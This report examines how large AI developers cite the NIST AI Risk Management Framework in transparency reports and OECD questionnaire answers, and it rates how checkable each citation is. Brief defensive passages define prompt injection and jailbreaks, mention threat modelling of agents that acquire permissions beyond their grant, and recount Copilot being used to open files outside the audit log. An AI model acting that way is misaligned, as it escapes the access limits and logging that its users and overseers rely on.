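# How large AI developers cite the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in their transparency and safety reports

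## The NIST framework and the documents that cite it

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is US government guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and guidance, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The advice is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it has to suit both a bank with a credit-scoring tool and a company that trains large language models.

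Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all refer to the AI RMF in their safety publications. These references range from a single sentence to a whole chapter organized around the framework. How much an outsider can learn from a reference depends on what the AI RMF commits its users to, which is rather little by design, and on the type of document the reference appears in.

### What "voluntary" means

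Congress asked for a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's answers to common questions. The drafting took 18 months. NIST credits more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government with contributions in *AI Risk Management Framework*, an overview on its resource site. It held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

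The case for a new document was that older guidance on software risk left gaps. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists some of them: training data can become outdated, large pre-trained models can fail in ways their builders struggle to predict, and existing frameworks could not adequately manage harmful bias or the risks of generative AI.

NIST announced the AI RMF as a "guidance document for voluntary use", so organisations may use all of it, some of its items or none. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook that suggests actions for each item. It describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them.

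NIST does not certify anyone under the AI RMF either, so a company that called its AI "NIST-certified" under the framework would be claiming a certification that does not exist. *NIST AI RMF 101*, a primer by the consultancy CompliancePoint, contrasts the framework with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems under which organisations can be certified.

NIST also states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It says organisations should follow their sector's established rules, or define a reasonable tolerance themselves if there are none. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts as long as people disagree about how to set tolerances. The severe risks of the most capable AI models are perhaps the clearest example, because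 no settled tolerance exists for them.

In one of the framework's stricter passages, NIST says that an organisation whose AI system poses an unacceptable risk, for instance a catastrophic one, should safely stop developing and deploying it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". Taken alone, that is close to a commitment to pause, but the organisation that builds the system also decides which risks are unacceptable and when they are sufficiently managed.

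### Four functions and 72 outcomes

The core of the AI RMF is a set of four tables, one for each of its functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The functions are divided into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Measure has the most subcategories, with 22, and Manage the fewest, with 13. Each subcategory describes a condition that should hold in the organisation.

Govern covers policies, culture and lines of responsibility, and it applies across the other three functions. Under GOVERN 2.3, for instance, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". The company decides which executive takes this responsibility, what powers they have and whom they answer to.

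In the Map function, an organization establishes what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. The full text of MAP 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

The Measure function covers testing and monitoring. MEASURE 2.6 calls for organizations to evaluate safety risks regularly and to demonstrate that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST does not name a test that would demonstrate this.

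In the Manage function, the organisation acts on what it has learned. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

Under MAP 1.5, MEASURE 2.6 and MANAGE 1.1, a company documents how much risk it will accept, tests the system against its own limit and then decides whether to proceed. A developer that refuses to release any model that gives a novice measurable help towards a biological weapon could satisfy all three subcategories, and so could one that tolerates a good deal of such help. MANAGE 1.3 lists "accepting" a high-priority risk as a possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it. Under MEASURE 1.1, a company may leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the omission.

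NIST deliberately left out numerical limits and approved tests. It wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so that organisations of any size could use it for any AI technology. It had good reason to do this, because a numerical limit that made sense for a hiring tool would be meaningless for a chatbot, and a list of approved tests from January 2023 would soon have become outdated. But an outside reader who learns that a company follows the AI RMF may conclude that the company has some process for setting limits without knowing what those limits are.

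NIST names seven groups of characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy: validity and reliability, which are the base for the rest; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, including the control of harmful bias. A company can therefore cite the AI RMF honestly for its work on privacy or bias, even if that work has nothing to do with catastrophic misuse.

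When NIST published the AI RMF, it left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had improved their risk management. NIST also warned that using the framework would not by itself produce the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management depends on.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST expected users to adapt the framework by writing profiles. A profile applies the functions and subcategories to one setting, such as hiring, or to a technology that many sectors share, such as large language models. An organisation can also write a Current Profile of how it manages AI risk today and a Target Profile of how it wants to manage it. The gaps between the two are what it needs to fix. NIST does not supply a template for profiles.

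On 26 July 2024, NIST released the profile that matters most to AI developers, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. *NIST / AI 600-1 GenAI Profile*, a catalogue entry by the vendor LatticeFlow, counts 12 risk categories and more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. NIST arranged the actions under the framework's four functions. The risk categories include confabulation (when a model confidently produces false statements), data privacy, intellectual property, and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

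A company that cites the Generative AI Profile is at least citing guidance on the kind of product it sells, and readers can check whether the company addresses each of the profile's 12 risks. However, the profile's actions are suggestions, and the company sets its own risk tolerance.

### A text under revision

NIST promised in 2023 to treat the AI RMF as a living document and to review it formally no later than 2028. According to a notice above NIST's online *Executive Summary* of the framework, the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the agency, among other tasks, to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

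The effect on version 1.0 would be uneven. Its running text contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". The closest it comes to climate change is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. Diversity, equity and inclusion are in the title of one category, GOVERN 3, and MAP 1.2 calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Misinformation is more of an issue for the Generative AI Profile, which includes information integrity among its risk categories.

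In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* home page offered version 1.0 for download with a notice that the agency was revising it. The page listed no draft of a successor, although some vendors' posts describe a version 2.0 draft. At the end of August, NIST was still working on the update and planned to change the Playbook only afterwards. Citations that companies had published by then refer, in substance, to the January 2023 text, and a company that had matched its practices to GOVERN 3 may find that the revision removes that category.

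NIST has continued to add to the framework. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), written for NIST, outlined a profile to guide critical infrastructure operators who bring AI into their information technology and industrial control systems.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The day after the order, NIST's AI topic page, retitled *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" by its original name.

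### Where the citations appear

Companies cite the AI RMF in several kinds of document, and they write each kind for a different audience.

A responsible AI report is a company's periodic public account of how it governs all its AI products. Because its scope is close to that of the AI RMF, it is a natural place to discuss the framework at length. The company chooses what to include and hopes to reassure readers, including customers and investors.

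A frontier safety framework is much narrower. It states a developer's own policy for severe risks from its most capable models, usually with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as biology or hacking at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. NIST declined to supply such thresholds. A frontier safety framework may therefore hardly mention the AI RMF simply because the RMF offers little help with setting them, so few mentions are not good evidence that the developer is indifferent to risk.

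Since 2025, some developers have also published compliance frameworks to meet a legal duty to describe how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and includes a clause on how large developers incorporate national and international standards. A developer that cites NIST in a compliance framework may be doing so to comply with that clause.

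A system card accompanies a particular model and reports what the developer tested before release, what it found and which safeguards it applied, so a citation there can in principle refer to a specific piece of work. With questionnaires, someone other than the developer chooses the questions. The main example is the Hiroshima reporting framework, through which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks organisations how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

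### Five steps of citation strength

A developer can cite the NIST framework by writing "We support the NIST framework" or by filling in a 72-row table, but the table gives an outsider far more to check. The scale below ranks citations by how much a reader could check. It does not rank companies by safety, because a careful developer may mention NIST once in passing and a careless one may fill in the whole table.

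1. A bare mention. The company names the AI RMF, perhaps in a list of standards or of initiatives that it supports. A reader can confirm that the name is there and sometimes which version the company means. Almost nothing about the company's conduct could make the mention false.

2. A claim to be "informed by" or "aligned with" the framework. Here a reader can compare the company's published practices with the subcategories and look for conflicts. A developer whose executives took no responsibility for release decisions would be hard to square with GOVERN 2.3. But NIST lets users take as little as they like, so there is no agreed amount of overlap at which "aligned" becomes true. "Informed by" is weaker still, since it would be true if the drafters had read the framework and used one idea from it.

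3. Use of the four functions to organise a report. A reader can see what the company places under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, notice if one of them is thin, and compare one year's report with the next. The headings are broad enough to hold almost any governance programme. They cannot show whether the functions guided the work or an editor sorted finished work under them.

4. A crosswalk by subcategory, meaning a table that matches the company's practices to AI RMF items one by one. A reader can count the rows against the 72, find the gaps, and judge whether each practice would bring about the outcome beside it.

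5. An assessment by an outsider. Someone other than the company examines its practices against the framework. A reader can check who the assessor was, who paid, which products and dates the work covered, and whether the findings are public.

The fourth step exposes much more to criticism than the third, though it may not take much more work. NIST (2025) invites outsiders to contribute crosswalks between the AI RMF and other frameworks, and one person can make one quickly. Saxton drafted *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and finished reviewing it the next day. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* matches all 72 subcategories to the AI Adoption Controls Framework, a separate set of controls for organisations that take up AI. It lists 47 direct matches and 25 partial ones, with a confidence rating for every row. Anyone can open a row, follow the link to the control and dispute the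 match. But no row can establish that a working organisation has ever applied the control, and neither can a crosswalk that a company writes about itself.

Only the fifth step offers evidence from outside the company, and the AI RMF does not require it. A company can meet MEASURE 1.3 by using either independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Because NIST sets no pass mark anywhere in the framework, an outside assessor has to supply one or accept the company's. A verdict that a developer "meets" the AI RMF is therefore of little use to a reader who cannot see the criteria the assessor used.

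## Annual responsible AI reports from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google have both reached the third step of that scale, because each has organised an annual report around the NIST framework's four functions. Microsoft has done this three times in a row, while Google did it once, in February 2025, and had switched to its own headings by the following February. The reports also contain better evidence of whether the framework changed how either company works, especially Microsoft's account of how it rewrote its internal rules.

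### Three years of Microsoft reports

In July 2023, Microsoft went beyond the voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies had made to the White House by promising an annual report on its responsible AI programme. The first, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), has a chapter on building generative AI applications, with one part for each function of the AI RMF. Microsoft writes there that the internal requirements it drew up for generative AI in 2023 "align with the core functions" of the framework.

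Under those requirements, a product team starts in Map with an impact assessment, which lists the harms an application might cause. Security staff look for ways to attack it, and red teamers (people who probe a system as an adversary would) try to make it fail. In Measure, the team quantifies the risks it has found. It might estimate how often the application produces violent content, or the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the safety rules). Manage covers the remedies, such as content filters, labels on AI-generated images and tools for withdrawing a faulty version.

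Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has the same four headings. In both years, Microsoft covered its decisions about whether to release a product in a chapter separate from the four functions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) puts these decisions in the same chapter as the functions. That chapter now covers Govern, Map, Measure, Manage, Release and a set of post-release steps. Microsoft says it aligns its work with NIST's functions and complements them with central oversight before release, and the report's web page uses the same wording.

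Stable headings make some figures easier to follow from year to year. Microsoft counted 67 operations by its AI Red Team in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, which fits its statement that the testing grew 1.5 times. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert review in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. This second comparison is less exact because Microsoft switched from calendar years to years ending in June, so neither total includes cases from the first half of 2025.

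Other figures can't be compared from one year to the next. For 2024, Microsoft claimed that malicious use played a part in every incident and that none came from a malfunction or a problem during ordinary use. For 2025, it instead breaks down its security and safety cases by type, with 13% under "AI-derived harm". A case is not necessarily an incident, so a reader can't tell whether the 2024 claim also holds for 2025.

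Microsoft has also moved work between headings. Its 2024 and 2025 reports discussed red teaming under Map, but the 2026 report puts the Red Team's annual count under Measure. Either place is defensible, since attacking a model can uncover an unknown risk or test a known one. But a reader who compared only the Measure chapters would overestimate how much Microsoft's testing had grown.

### What the 2026 report puts under each function

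The Govern part describes Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly to provide oversight. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and corporate vice presidents from across the business sit on it. The leaders of the responsible AI programme also report to a committee of the board. Microsoft says that 99% of employees have completed its business conduct training, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. It also updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI.

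Under Map, Microsoft describes a central catalogue that tracks dozens of risks, including those to security, privacy and users' mental wellbeing. The main new element is a method of threat modelling for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. Engineers use it to consider, for instance, whether an agent could acquire permissions it shouldn't have, or whether an attacker could plant false information in its memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these techniques.

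The Measure part covers outside testers as well as the Red Team. Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

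Under Manage, Microsoft reports that it extended its defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to an AI system in a web page or an email. It also gave customers more ways to restrict what their agents can do, and since January 2026 it has published 20 "cards" describing the capabilities and limitations of particular applications and platforms.

To handle problems after release, Microsoft wrote incident response playbooks for 13 topics in 2025, so that its security, product and legal staff would follow the same process. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft warns that its breakdown of these cases is "directional rather than precise".

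The report also describes one failure in some detail. External researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without the access appearing in the audit log that customers rely on. A separate internal logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the audit log. This account is more informative than the number of playbooks because it shows what failed and how Microsoft checked whether customers had been harmed.

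Most of the other figures measure activity. The rise from 67 red-team operations to more than 100 could mean that Microsoft tests each product more thoroughly, or just that it has more products to test. Microsoft doesn't report how many launches the Red Team skipped, a number that would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Release as a separate step

NIST put the decision about whether a system should go ahead under its Manage function, as MANAGE 1.1. Microsoft has made this decision a separate step, in which central reviewers check that a product team has mapped, measured and managed the risks. This is a substantive addition because the people who built a product usually want to ship it, and the review gives someone else a chance to object.

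The broader of the two review processes covers generative AI. According to Microsoft, an employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and a set of rules then determines its risk level and the requirements that apply. Nearly 2,500 cases in a year is about 48 a week, so experts can hardly spend long on each one. The process therefore depends heavily on whether the questions identify the difficult cases.

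The narrower process, Sensitive Uses, covers products whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that prioritises access to healthcare would meet the first criterion. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, including more than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers.

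Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a user's Microsoft 365 account, went through this process. Reviewers and the Red Team identified prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and unreliable behaviour as the main risks, and the product team tested for them. The team then made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

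Microsoft describes some of the totals inconsistently. In its summary, it calls the 2,500 generative AI "releases", but elsewhere it calls them cases that teams submitted to get guidance, and a submission may never become a release. Microsoft also says on one page that agentic AI made up 30% of the 2,500 cases, and on others that it made up 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases. Both could be true, but a reader estimating how many agents Microsoft had reviewed would get very different answers depending on the page.

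### The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote its internal rulebook for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams have since rebuilt it. The new version, described in the 2026 report, has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for AI applications that it gets from other companies.

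Microsoft sorts the map, measure and manage requirements for its own technology into two types. Core requirements apply at every layer, from models to the platforms on which customers develop AI to finished applications. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive interactions.

A team building a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users would begin with the core requirements for applications. The first is to "know" the technology, which means identifying which capabilities or uses need further assessment. Memory and open-ended conversation would trigger the Sensitive Interactions Policy, a set of scenario requirements. The team would then have to prevent the chatbot from behaving too much like a person and set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young users. If the chatbot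 could also act as an agent, the requirements for agents would presumably apply.

This design lets Microsoft add a scenario without rewriting the core. It also connects the Standard to separate policies, including Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the most dangerous capabilities.

The structure of the Standard is better evidence of NIST's influence than the structure of a report, because the Standard sets requirements for engineers. If those requirements follow the map, measure and manage sequence, product teams encounter it during development, and it would remain even if Microsoft's communications staff stopped mentioning it. Misdescribing the Standard would also be risky, since many employees would notice.

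However, this evidence is limited because it comes from Microsoft, which describes the Standard's structure at length but few of its requirements. "Map", "measure" and "manage" are also ordinary verbs, so a requirement that Microsoft files under "measure" may not resemble any of NIST's subcategories for Measure. Readers can't check this without the text of the requirements.

Microsoft structured the Deployer Chapter differently, around four objectives: assess the application, deploy trustworthy applications, detect and respond to issues, and inform users. These could have fit under NIST's headings fairly easily. If Microsoft had wanted the NIST functions only for show, it would probably have used them in both chapters, so using them in only one is mild evidence that it adopts NIST's vocabulary where it finds it helpful.

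### Did Microsoft relabel an older programme?

Microsoft formally adopted its AI principles and set up its AI Red Team in 2018. The Standard and the Sensitive Uses reviews date from 2019, and Microsoft revised the Standard in 2022. NIST did not publish the AI RMF until January 2023, so a sceptic could argue that Microsoft described an existing programme in NIST's terms.

The sceptic is right that the AI RMF can't be the reason those parts of the programme exist. Some of the resemblance may even come from the framework following company practice, since NIST consulted companies while drafting it, and a framework that records existing good practice will fit companies that already follow it.

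The objection is weaker for Microsoft's later work. Microsoft says the approach to generative AI releases it created in 2023 builds on the Standard and the AI RMF. It rebuilt the Standard after that. NIST could have influenced both the approach and the rebuilt Standard, though the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

Microsoft gives other reasons for the rebuild. Its products had become more complicated, with interdependent models, platforms and agents, and the law was changing quickly. To prepare the Standard for new regulation, Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. It doesn't credit NIST with any particular requirement. "Deployer", the title of one of the two chapters, is also a legal category in the EU's AI Act. The new Standard most likely took some of its organising verbs from NIST and much of its content from elsewhere.

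Better evidence would be a requirement that Microsoft added after January 2023, that closely matches an AI RMF subcategory, and that no law or customer had demanded. The annual reports don't identify one, but someone with the full text of the old and new Standards could look for it.

Using NIST's terms for existing practices could be useful even if the practices themselves don't change. Microsoft makes roughly this case for common standards, arguing that they make AI governance more consistent and comparable, and that customers in regulated industries need confidence in their suppliers. A bank that bases its risk programme on NIST's functions could use Microsoft's test results directly in its Measure work. If every supplier used its own terms, the bank would have to translate each set.

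Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument. In 2025 it sorted its customer products in the same way, into tools to map and measure risks and tools to manage them. By then it had released 30 responsible AI tools with more than 155 features. Customers who think in NIST's terms can easily see which of these to use. Microsoft's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gives the company a reason to keep the labels whether or not they guide its own engineers.

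### Four subcategories against the 2026 report

Microsoft doesn't cite any numbered NIST subcategory in the 2026 report, so readers have to match its disclosures to the subcategories themselves. The table below compares one subcategory from each function with Microsoft's disclosures.

| AI RMF subcategory | What Microsoft discloses | What Microsoft omits |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | The leaders of the Responsible AI Council, its quarterly meetings and its link to the board | Who approves a particular release, and who can overrule that person |
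| MAP 1.5: the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances | The criteria for Sensitive Uses, and a catalogue of dozens of risks | How much of each risk it will accept |
| MEASURE 2.6: regular evaluation demonstrates that the remaining risk is within tolerance | The number of red-team operations and the stages of testing for some products | Failure rates for those products, and the results that would block a release |
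| MANAGE 1.1: the organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed | The number of reviews, and the phased release of several products | How many products reviewers refused, delayed or sent back |

Microsoft may well have documented its risk tolerances internally, so these omissions don't show that it falls short of the AI RMF. But readers can't confirm from the report whether it has documented them.

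The most basic gap is that Microsoft never states its risk tolerance for most of its products, even though it defines Manage as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". It explains which uses will trigger a closer review, but not which test results would cause a product to fail that review.

Microsoft clearly explains how it tested its image generators. For MAI-Image-1, the team first confirmed that the raw model could produce some harmful images. It then turned on filters for prompts and images, attacked the filtered system with its own adversarial prompts, added more detectors and ran an external benchmark. Finally, it looked at child safety and found that the model could draw children when a prompt merely implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

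For the successor, MAI-Image-2, the team reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft concluded that the risk was low, but doesn't say how many potentially harmful images the team found or how many would have been too many. It also reports that tests of Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, without saying what it was higher than.

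Microsoft has published more concrete results in the past. In its 2024 report, Microsoft described how NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, had tried to make Microsoft's Designer image tool illustrate false stories. Of the 275 resulting images, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft improved its safeguards, reran the prompts that had caused trouble and reported a rate of 3.6%. A year later, Microsoft reported that a version of its Phi-4 model had inferred sensitive attributes from people's voices, such as their personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do so cut this to 0.4%. Figures like these let a reader judge whether a safeguard worked, although they don't reveal Microsoft's limits.

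Disclosure would be most valuable for MANAGE 1.1. Every product in Microsoft's main case studies reached users, at least in a limited release. The report contains some evidence that the rules can stop a product. Under the Deployer Chapter, applications in restricted categories can't go ahead, and the team behind a customer service agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if the agent misses its quality bars. Microsoft doesn't say how often either has happened.

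Good reviewers get involved early and change a product before anyone has to refuse it, so a low number of refusals wouldn't prove that they approve products without scrutiny. In 2025, Microsoft gave the example of Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of radiology reports. The reviewers didn't block it, but to meet their requirements, the team left the feature off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until a radiologist had approved it.

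The most useful figure would be the number of reviews that led to a change. Without it, readers can't tell whether Microsoft was demanding in its nearly 2,500 reviews or approved almost everything. Microsoft could probably produce a close approximation, because in 2024 it launched an internal tool that tracks whether teams have completed their requirements.

### Google's single year with the NIST headings

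Google has published annual reports on AI responsibility since it adopted its AI Principles in 2018. The headings of its 2024 report were Research, Design, Govern and Share, but the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) uses NIST's four functions instead. In the foreword, a Google vice president describes the company's methods as "aligned to the NIST framework". Later in the report, Google makes the weaker claim that its approach "reflects key concepts in industry guidelines" like the AI RMF.

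Google listed its principles and policies, requirements for models and applications, and launch reviews under Govern. Map covers advice from outside experts and research on risks, including more than 300 published papers. Measure covers red teaming and safety evaluations. Manage covers safety filters, phased launches, tools for identifying AI-generated content, and public education about AI.

Launch decisions also appear under different headings, despite the shared vocabulary. Google describes under Govern how senior reviewers look at the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding whether to launch. NIST puts the equivalent decision under Manage, and Microsoft puts it under Release. A customer who compared only the Manage chapters of the two companies' reports would miss how either company decides to launch a product.

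The most specific reference to NIST in Google's 2025 report describes an internal taxonomy of AI risks. Google says it based the taxonomy on the AI RMF and its own experience, and that the taxonomy helps staff work out which risks matter for a given launch. This use of the framework is closer to Microsoft's Standard than to a chapter heading, because it could affect what a team tests. However, Google describes the taxonomy only briefly, naming broad areas such as safety, privacy, security and transparency that almost any company's list of AI risks would include. Google also says that a third party rated its cloud AI "mature" in an evaluation that drew on the AI RMF.

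In its February 2026 report, Google replaced NIST's four functions with seven layers of its own. The report doesn't mention NIST or explain why it dropped NIST's headings. The closest it comes is a general remark in the conclusion that governance must be "as dynamic as the technology itself".

Google seems to have changed the presentation of its safety work much more than the work itself. Several of the programmes it had described under the four functions were still running a year later, and some had grown. In 2025, Google listed its Secure AI Framework, which is its guidance on AI security, under Govern, and a year later it had extended the framework to AI agents. In the 2025 report, SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated content, was a launch requirement for some applications. By the next report, Google had added a portal where people could check content for the watermark.

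If Google kept its processes when it dropped the NIST headings, it probably hadn't rebuilt them when it adopted those headings the year before. Google used three sets of headings in three years, and large companies don't usually redesign their launch procedures that often. Google probably used the 2025 headings to explain existing work to readers who knew the AI RMF.

Politics may have played some part. The White House had directed NIST to revise the AI RMF about seven months before the 2026 report came out, and a company might not want to organise its report around a text that was about to change. This is a guess, and Microsoft kept the headings during the same revision, which counts against it.

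The change makes it harder to trace how Google's testing developed between the two reports, because readers can no longer compare one Measure chapter with the next and have to find the relevant passages under different headings. It is also unclear whether Google's staff still consult the risk taxonomy before every launch or have replaced it with something not based on NIST's work.

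## Answers to the OECD's questionnaire for AI developers

Every company answers the same questions in the OECD's questionnaire for AI developers, so the answers are easier to compare than Microsoft's and Google's annual reports, in which each company chooses what to discuss. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all filled in the questionnaire during 2025. Three of them named the AI RMF, all in answer to the question about which standards they use to govern AI.

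### How the questionnaire works

The questionnaire, known as the Hiroshima reporting framework, grew out of a G7 initiative that began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations applied it. The framework launched on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Leading AI companies helped develop the questions, along with academics and civil society groups, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a pilot version.

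There are seven sections, running from risk identification to the wider benefits of AI, and most questions invite an answer of any length. Four of them matter most here:

- 1a asks how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks.
- 1g asks whether it contributes to, or uses, international technical standards or best practices for evaluating risks.
- 4a asks how it has built AI risk management into its governance, and when it updates its policies.
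- 4h asks whether it uses international technical standards or best practices for managing AI risk and for its governance policies.

None of these questions mentions NIST. The AI RMF is guidance from a US agency, so it fits the term "best practice" better than "international technical standard", and a company could leave it out and still answer the question. Question 1g is even less specific, because a company can answer it by listing the committees it sits on, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon mostly did.

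The OECD lists 25 submissions from 2025, and the respondents range from Microsoft to a preparatory school in South Korea. It published another 31 on 2 October 2026, including new ones from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon had not made a second submission by late November, so 2025 is the only year when all five companies took part.

The OECD publishes the answers it receives but does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. It warns that listing a company does not mean it endorses the company's practices or certifies that the company complies with the code.

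### Who names the AI RMF

All five companies gave their submissions the same title, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), but the lengths vary widely. Microsoft's runs to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30, Google's to 28, Amazon's to 23 and Anthropic's to 10, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

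| Company | Where it names the AI RMF | What it claims | Step on the citation scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1g, 4h | It commented on drafts, and it uses the framework and the Playbook | 2 |
| Google | 1a, 4h | Its risk taxonomy builds on the framework, which it says it follows | 2 |
| OpenAI | 4h | Its governance and risk programmes align with the framework | 2 |
| Amazon | In none of its answers on risk and governance | It uses standards "as helpful" and names none in 4h | None |
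| Anthropic | Nowhere | It refers readers to its own website | None |

Length explains only part of this. Sixty pages leave more room for naming things than 10 do, but Amazon wrote nearly as much as Google.

Google makes the strongest claim. It writes under 4h, "We follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", and cites its "most recent" Responsible AI Progress Report as the documentation. In that report, Google claimed only that its methods were "aligned to" the framework, and it offered no new evidence for the stronger wording in the questionnaire. Google has since published another progress report, which dropped NIST.

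Under 1a, Google says its risk taxonomy, which it also described in its annual report, builds on "industry guidelines such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", although the framework is a government document. The PDF copy of the answers (Google, 2025) links to that report and to NIST's general page on the framework, but neither shows which risks in the taxonomy came from NIST.

In its answer to question 4h, Microsoft says that it uses the AI RMF, the Playbook and ISO/IEC 42001. Everything in the first two is optional, so this doesn't show how much of them Microsoft follows. Microsoft adds that such frameworks help it bring AI risk into its wider risk management, but it doesn't name a policy that it changed because of them.

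Under 1a, Microsoft describes its programme as one to "map, measure, and manage" risks, which are NIST's terms. The same verbs recur in its answers about testing, staff and research, where the OECD hadn't asked about standards. Under 1c, Microsoft replaces the OECD's "risk identification and evaluation" with "mapping and measurement". It would probably have kept the OECD's wording there if it had adopted NIST's terms only for the benefit of outsiders.

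Microsoft also discloses in its answer to question 1g that it gave NIST feedback on drafts of the AI RMF, so parts of the framework it now cites may be based on its own suggestions.

OpenAI names the AI RMF once, in a list of frameworks with which its programmes "align". It also says that these standards inform the design of its controls and the structure of its governance documents and training. If the AI RMF had shaped a document's structure, a reader should be able to see that in the document. But OpenAI makes the claim about the whole list, which includes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard it says in the same answer it was still reviewing "for future alignment". The claim can't be literally true of every item on the list, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

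### Mentions of NIST that don't count

A word search for "NIST" would make OpenAI and Amazon look more attached to the AI RMF than they are.

Under 1a, OpenAI says that its general risk management principles are "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST", without specifying which NIST publication it means. It may well mean NIST's cybersecurity guidance, since ISO 27001 is an information security standard and OpenAI cites SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, elsewhere in its answers.

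Amazon mentions NIST several times, always as an organisation it works with. It takes part in forums that NIST organises, belongs to the agency's AI safety consortium and has committed $5 million in computing credits to that consortium. A company could support NIST's work in all these ways without reading the AI RMF. When the OECD asked directly about standards for risk management in question 4h, Amazon replied that it uses them "as helpful to support our internal governance practices", which confirms that it uses such standards but adds little else.

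Amazon has a partial excuse, because its submission mainly covers its Nova models and the AI RMF suits a company-wide programme better than a description of one model family.

Anthropic answered nearly every question by naming a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. For question 4h, it cited the hub's section on technical standards, its Responsible Scaling Policy (its frontier safety framework) and a page of security certificates. This saves duplication but defeats much of the purpose of a common questionnaire, because readers have to assemble the answer themselves and Anthropic can edit the pages at any time. It has evidently done so, since the hub's page *Voluntary commitments* now describes its compliance framework for SB 53, a law that took effect more than eight months after Anthropic submitted its answers.

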